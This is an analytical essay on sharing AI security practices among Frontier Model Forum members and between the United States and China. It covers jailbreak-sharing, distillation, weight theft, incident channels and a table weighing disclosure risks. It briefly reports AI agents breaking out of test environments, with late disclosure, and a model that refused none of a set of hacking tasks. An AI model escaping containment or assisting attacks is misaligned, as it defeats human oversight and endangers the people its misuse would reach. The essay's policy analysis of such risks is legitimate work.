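There is little public evidence that sharing reduces harm. The FMF reports concrete improvements to its members' safety and security. There is no particular reason to doubt this, since a company that receives a working jailbreak can test it and fix the problem. But without figures, outsiders can't tell whether the members would have found most of the same problems themselves.

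Distillation provides a rough test of whether sharing works, and it did not stop determined copiers. The largest distillation campaigns that Anthropic has described took place between May and July 2026, after the companies had reportedly begun sharing evidence. Sharing may have helped Anthropic find those campaigns, and they might have been larger without it.

Older sharing bodies, such as FS-ISAC, which banks set up for the financial industry in 1999, have lasted partly because their members find the warnings useful. That is some evidence of value, but companies also keep up memberships out of habit or because regulators like to see them. The British trial in which shared intelligence helped a platform detect more fraudulent adverts is more informative because it measured a result, but detecting more adverts doesn't necessarily mean that fraudsters stole less money.

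Supporters of the 2015 law often point to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group that broke into American telecommunications networks. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the law with enabling a stronger response, in which companies and the FBI contained the hackers in the United States and shared information with 80 other countries. The cooperation seems to have been valuable, but it is less clear that the companies needed the law to cooperate. The hackers were also already inside the networks when the response began.

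The law expired for about six weeks in October and November 2025, and Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) found that the effect on sharing appeared limited. But companies may have expected Congress to restore their protection, as it soon did, so this is weak evidence of what a permanent lapse would do. AI companies might also be more cautious than companies with ten years' practice at sharing. Industry groups told Congress that Gold Eagle would be at risk without the law, according to Federal News Network.

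Sharing information also requires recipients who have time to use it. MS-ISAC serves American state and local governments, many of which have fewer than five security employees. SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026) describes a trial in which these governments will use OpenAI's technology to find flaws and decide which to fix first. This may help a small town more than another list of suspicious addresses that its staff don't have time to read.

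The FMF could produce much better evidence with little effort. Before acting on a warning, each member could record whether its own systems had already flagged the accounts or the jailbreak. If company B had already flagged 25 of the 32 accounts it banned, the warning helped it find only the other seven. The FMF could publish totals across all members, and the typical delay between a warning and a fix, without revealing what each company had missed.

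Voluntary exchange probably works well enough for jailbreaks and distillation, where a company that shares can expect something useful in return. It works much less well for embarrassing events. In 2026, OpenAI and other developers disclosed a series of cases in which their AI agents had broken out of test environments. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that the disclosures often came weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered the breakouts. At least OpenAI already had a sharing agreement in place, though it was not designed to require reports of such events.

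That is a good reason to make reporting compulsory for a short list of severe events. The list should include weight theft even if no one has been hurt yet, because warnings to software makers and other developers are most useful before the thief has worked out how to run the model.

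## Sharing practices between the United States and China

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum are American companies, while the best open-weight models are Chinese. A warning shared only within the forum therefore doesn't reach the developers of many models that criminals can use. The American and Chinese governments began discussing AI again in 2026, but they have agreed on less than some of the announcements suggest.

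### What Washington and Beijing have said

The previous attempt at talks went badly. The United States sent mainly technical experts to a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but formal contact on AI risks then stopped.

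Discussion of AI between the two governments resumed with President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the coming talks as a way to keep powerful models from non-state actors and expected them to start within four to eight weeks. China's foreign ministry announced a "constructive exchange" and an intergovernmental dialogue on AI without saying what the dialogue would cover, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. AsiaOne reported that Bessent also told an interviewer the United States would put in "US best practices, US values" and "roll those out to the world", which sounds more like exporting rules than exchanging practices.

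The first session took place on 20 September, when Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met for 12 hours in New York. The next day, Bessent said that the two countries had formalised the talks and wanted an "incident line". He said the next step would be to define protocols for uncontrollable AI agents and for non-state actors' cyber and biological weapons, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. Sedensky noted that the Chinese state news agency Xinhua mentioned only issues "relating to AI".

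ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the two governments agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and a further dialogue in November. In its statement, the Chinese foreign ministry said the dialogue would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". The White House statement used similar terms but wrote "SI", for "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash, and who would answer calls on the channel.

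People on the Chinese negotiating side seem to have had similar questions. In October, Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* carried a commentary based on conversations with some of them by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. It proposed that the two countries first agree on what counts as a major risk, and then on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen if one side failed to report. Its main examples were models that escape human control rather than criminals who misuse them.

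On 10 November Bessent added that the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the countries' differences.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China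 leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement.

The two countries had scheduled their next AI session for 27 November, under the arrangements they use for trade talks, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Bessent and He, who led the September session, are both economic officials. If they bring few specialists, the talks could have a problem similar to the one in 2024.

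By late November, the two governments had agreed on a channel and on more talks. The protocol on non-state actors that Bessent described in May still had to be defined in September, and none of Bessent, Trump or Xi mentioned it in their reported remarks about Shenzhen.

### Why help a rival protect its models

The case for sharing safety practices between the two countries depends on four assumptions: that criminals threaten both countries, that those criminals will use whichever suitable model is least protected, that a developer can describe a protective practice without revealing its own capabilities or weaknesses, and that the recipient will use what it learns.

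The most direct treatment of this argument is a set of Brookings essays by two American and two Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings runs with Tsinghua University in Beijing. Kyle Chan, who opens the collection, thinks both countries have an interest in protecting their infrastructure and public safety from AI-enabled attacks. There is much more public evidence of such attacks on American targets than on Chinese ones, partly because American companies publish more about them. But China may be more exposed through software that only Chinese hospitals or banks run, which nobody in Project Glasswing was likely to be checking. MacCarthy and Schonander note that the project included no Chinese institutions and that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Chinese users still benefit when the project fixes a browser that everyone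 uses.

Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese authors, adds that the danger a model poses depends on where it is used as well as on its abilities, and calls this "contextual risk". AI tools for biological design, for example, are most dangerous where laboratories have weak oversight and materials cross borders easily. The same model could therefore pose quite different threats in the two countries. That is a reason for them to compare their experiences, but it also means one country's practices may not suit the other.

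Chan calls the search for the least restrictive model "safety arbitrage". Suppose three models are good enough for a particular crime, and jailbreaking either of the first two costs $14,000 while jailbreaking the third costs $300. If the cost of jailbreaking the first two doubled, an attacker would still pay $300 to use the third. Raising the cost of jailbreaking the third to $3,000 would make the crime ten times as expensive to start. A developer with strong safeguards may therefore do more good by helping a competitor with weaker safeguards than by improving its own.

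Those prices are close to the ones FAR.AI estimated in July, but the cheapest model in that comparison was Grok 4.5, which is American. The US government could fix that part of the problem without China's cooperation. The underground trade in Claude and Gemini accounts also shows that some criminals will pay extra for a better model. Arbitrage between countries matters most for jobs that a Chinese model can do well enough. There may be quite a few of these, since GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks.

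### Whether the recipient would use it

Michael O'Hanlon, the other American author in the Brookings collection, supports Chan's proposals but doubts that they are enough. Outsiders have more trouble checking what goes on in biological laboratories and computers than in nuclear facilities, which are large and distinctive. Governments have never agreed on a way to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. O'Hanlon thinks efforts against illicit activity will succeed only if the major powers act with a shared purpose, and he ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a formula for coexistence. But making security cooperation wait for a settlement over Taiwan would delay it for a long time.

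MacCarthy and Schonander avoid the verification problem by not asking for promises. In their version, technical experts from each government regularly explain how they assess and reduce a few specific risks, and neither side adopts a practice in return for anything. The 2024 statements on nuclear weapons worked this way, since each country already wanted human control of those weapons for its own reasons. They also cite two people who want more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that would place some limits on both countries' AI, and the analyst Paul Triolo suggests red lines that would cover model theft and use by non-state actors.

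The case for sharing practices without inspections is convincing when the practices protect the company that adopts them. A Chinese company doesn't want criminals to steal its unreleased model or run up bills on its customers' accounts, so nobody needs to check that it follows good advice. The case is less convincing for a filter that stops a paying customer from using the model to attack a hospital abroad, because the company pays for the filter and strangers get most of the benefit.

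How much certainty a sender needs also depends on what it gives up. Let p be the chance that the recipient uses a practice, B the harm this would prevent, and C the harm that disclosure might cause. Sharing is worthwhile if

pB > C

Sharing general advice does almost no harm, so even a 10% chance that someone acts on it is enough to justify sharing it. Sharing a secret that could do more harm than good is a mistake, even if the recipient is certain to use it well.

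### Which practices give the most away

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers three risks of joint safety research: it could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information, or give a partner opportunities to do harm. The paper finds that shared protocols and research on verification may be suitable areas for cooperation. The same three risks can help sort practices for guarding against criminals and terrorists. The table starts with the practices that are safest to disclose.

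| Practice | What a rival could learn | What a criminal could do with a leak | Sensible way to share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-vetting checklist | Little that isn't already public | Prepare for the questions | Publish it |
| Fraud-ring indicator, such as a payment card or phone number | Which accounts the sender watches, and perhaps who uses them | Abandon the accounts | Case by case, through the police |
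| Methods for testing models before release | How the sender measures danger, and possibly how capable its models are | Little with the method, more with the test questions | Share methods, but not dangerous questions or unpublished scores |
| Set of working jailbreaks | Weak points in the sender's own safeguards | Use them at once | Tell only the developers whose models they break |
| Detailed data-centre design | The layout, the suppliers and any gaps in the defences | Plan a theft | Share general standards only |

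A blank vetting checklist is harmless to share because it lists what any careful employer would ask. RAND has already published much of what a developer should do about insider threats, and Chinese companies can read it. In a meeting, developers could also share their experience of which checks found real problems and which only annoyed staff. But a foreign intelligence service could use a completed checklist to learn which engineers have access to the weights and which of them are in debt.

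Sharing fraud indicators reveals little about how to build a model, and it has the best record of the practices in the table, at least in related fields. Xi said in Shenzhen that cooperation against telephone and online fraud had brought positive results, and after the September summit both governments noted recent arrests in fentanyl cases. Chan also points to earlier cooperation on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs, though he calls it limited.

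Sharing indicators could endanger the people behind them. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so users there often go through the same resellers as criminals, and a list of suspicious accounts could easily include a journalist or a dissident. Chan suggests sharing prompts, patterns of behaviour and the possible identities of threat actors. Patterns seem safe enough to exchange routinely. The two countries should share names only through the police, for a specific crime that both recognise, and after someone has checked that the suspect isn't just a person one government dislikes.

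It is harder to decide which testing practices to share. A description of how to run a fair trial of people working with and without a model reveals almost nothing sensitive. But a good test of biological knowledge contains dangerous questions, and its scores would show a competitor where a model is strong. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart assessed Kimi K3 and published general results without publishing everything they had asked it. The United States and China could probably do something similar, sharing methods and general results while withholding dangerous questions and detailed scores.

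The risk of sharing a jailbreak depends as much on who receives it as on what it contains. If an American tester finds a prompt that breaks a Chinese company's hosted model, telling that company has little downside for the tester and may prevent a crime. Sharing prompts that also work on Claude is dangerous until Anthropic has fixed the vulnerability. Prompts that work on a downloadable model stay dangerous for longer, because the developer can't fix the copies people already have.

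A data-centre design is the worst item in the table to leak because its owner can't replace a building as quickly as a classifier. The general principles are already public in RAND's work on isolated data centres and in the draft American standards, and the details that remain secret are mostly those an attacker would want.

### What an alert could do

The incident channel is for reporting particular events, so its risks differ from those of exchanging practices. Chan would use it mainly when a non-state actor disguises an attack as coming from the other country. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack if AI agents accidentally got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. In both cases, a short message could help a good deal without revealing how anyone's models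 work, if the recipient believed it.

Thefts of model weights are harder to report. If a gang stole an American model, alerting Beijing would also inform a government that might want to buy the copy. But if the gang were running the model on rented chips in China, only the Chinese authorities could seize the machines. It would be sensible for the United States to share the location and ask for help without saying which model was stolen or how the thieves got in. It might still hesitate, because the Chinese authorities would then have the machines with the weights still on them. Agreeing on a definition of "incident" wouldn't solve this problem, but it would require both governments to decide beforehand which events they are willing to report.

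### The nuclear-lock precedent

One objection to sharing is that some safety techniques also make a rival's models better. The training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests is closely related to the training that teaches it to follow ordinary instructions, and a company that learns to measure a dangerous ability can also measure its progress towards building it. Sharing security practices has a similar side effect, because a Chinese laboratory that keeps out criminals will also be harder for American spies to enter.

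Governments faced a version of this problem with nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting some of its weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation. American officials made the idea known to the Soviet Union, because a Soviet weapon in the hands of a rogue officer would have endangered Americans too. The locks arguably made the Soviet arsenal more dependable, but they did not make its bombs more powerful. In the 1990s, however, the United States reportedly refused a Chinese request for help with such locks because it feared revealing too much about the design of its weapons.

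The two decisions support sharing the idea of a protection more than its detailed design. They also show where the comparison is limited, because a lock is a separate part that does one job, while some AI safety work changes how well the whole model performs. Account security, staff vetting and the isolation of weights are fairly similar to locks. Alignment is much less similar, and so are methods for reducing a model's factual errors, which any company would want in order to sell a better product. MacCarthy and Schonander include both alignment and reliability in the agenda they propose. An agenda restricted to theft and misuse by outsiders would help a competitor less, which is an argument for keeping to the subject Bessent announced in May.

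### Exchanging practices while spying

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told Fox News, "We spy on China, they spy on us," according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Says 'We Spy on China, They Spy on Us'*. He said he wasn't sure he would stop if the Chinese asked. The US government also accuses Chinese companies of copying American models, which the Chinese government denies. Treasury Secretary Bessent calls American leadership the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

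Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators suspected Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, and expected it to tighten its controls further. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department did restrict remote access to certain advanced chips. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had said in May that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Cai asked for a reciprocal exchange on incident reports, testing methods and red-teaming. Bessent's remark about "US values" probably added to Chinese suspicion.

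The two countries could still exchange information that would do no harm in the hands of an intelligence service. A simple rule is to assume that the other side's spies will read whatever is shared, and to share it only if that is acceptable. Under this rule, they could easily share the vetting checklist but not the data-centre drawings. Meetings carry a further risk that the rule does not address, because the specialists whom MacCarthy and Schonander want there know a lot that isn't on the agenda and would be attractive targets for recruitment.

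Qi would start with a narrow problem unrelated to either country's political system and expand the work as the two sides gain experience with each other. Possible starting points include parallel safety practices for answering chemical and biological questions, and limited exchanges between technical staff. Qi also insists that cooperation should not hold back legitimate development. American officials may read this as a way to keep export controls out of the discussion. MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep them out, as does McGuire, who favours tightening the controls, so the sides are fairly close on this point.

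### When the recipient publishes its weights

Advice on protecting model weights is of limited use to a company that plans to release them publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander report that almost all Chinese models are open, and they think it would be a mistake to use the talks to press China to change this. The Chinese government would see the pressure as a disguised attempt to hold back its industry, and pressing China would also conflict with US policy, which encourages open models for their "geostrategic value". Cai similarly warns against using AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models.

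Before publishing a model, a developer can still keep dangerous biology out of the training data, test a copy with the refusals removed, and give defenders early access. Data filtering looks especially promising to share. *Deep Ignorance* describes a method that costs little and is already public, so a Chinese company could try it without learning any American secret, though it would do little about hacking. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, which suggests that at least one Chinese developer will accept a small delay for security without a treaty.

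People on both sides want to discuss this stage. Bessent's exchange on testing before release would cover it, and *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Gilad Abiri, 2026), an article in the Chinese publication Caixin, proposes that the dialogue turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. Such requirements go further than an exchange of practices, but officials would need to know which tests work before they could sensibly require any, so the exchange would be useful whether or not rules came later.

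Sharing these practices can reduce safety arbitrage but can't eliminate it, because a company that adopts none of them can still publish a dangerous model that malicious users can switch to.

### More than two countries

Zheng Lefeng, the fourth Brookings author, considers cooperation between China and the United States necessary but far from sufficient. Efforts to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists relied on strict control of scarce materials, on governments that policed their own companies and citizens, and on wide agreement that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. Zheng writes that AI is "neither a high-threshold nor a centralized technology". Governments can't count copies of a model as they count kilograms of uranium, and if only two countries tighten their rules, malicious actors can move to a third.

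Chan would answer that American and Chinese companies develop the vast majority of the top models and that the two countries have the most powerful computing clusters. An agreement between them would therefore cover most of the supply of models suited to the most demanding attacks, at least for now. It would cover much less of the supply of models suited to fraud, because fraud doesn't need a top model and companies in other countries already publish capable ones.

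Zheng proposes starting with a government dialogue dedicated to non-state actors, then extending any agreed red lines to regional and global forums, and finally writing states' responsibilities into the work of the United Nations. The last step looks far off. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", and Chan told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely in the foreseeable future. MacCarthy and Schonander prefer a network of technical officials with no regulatory role. One such body, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has existed since 2024, but China was not an initial member.

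Qi is concerned about poorer countries, many of which face scams and attacks on infrastructure without enough people to investigate them. The Poipet network operated from one such country, Cambodia, using an American company's model. The United States and China can help these countries without waiting for a global agreement. Advice on protecting accounts and recognising scam operations is among the safer items in the table to share, so the two governments could publish it in Khmer as well as English and Chinese.
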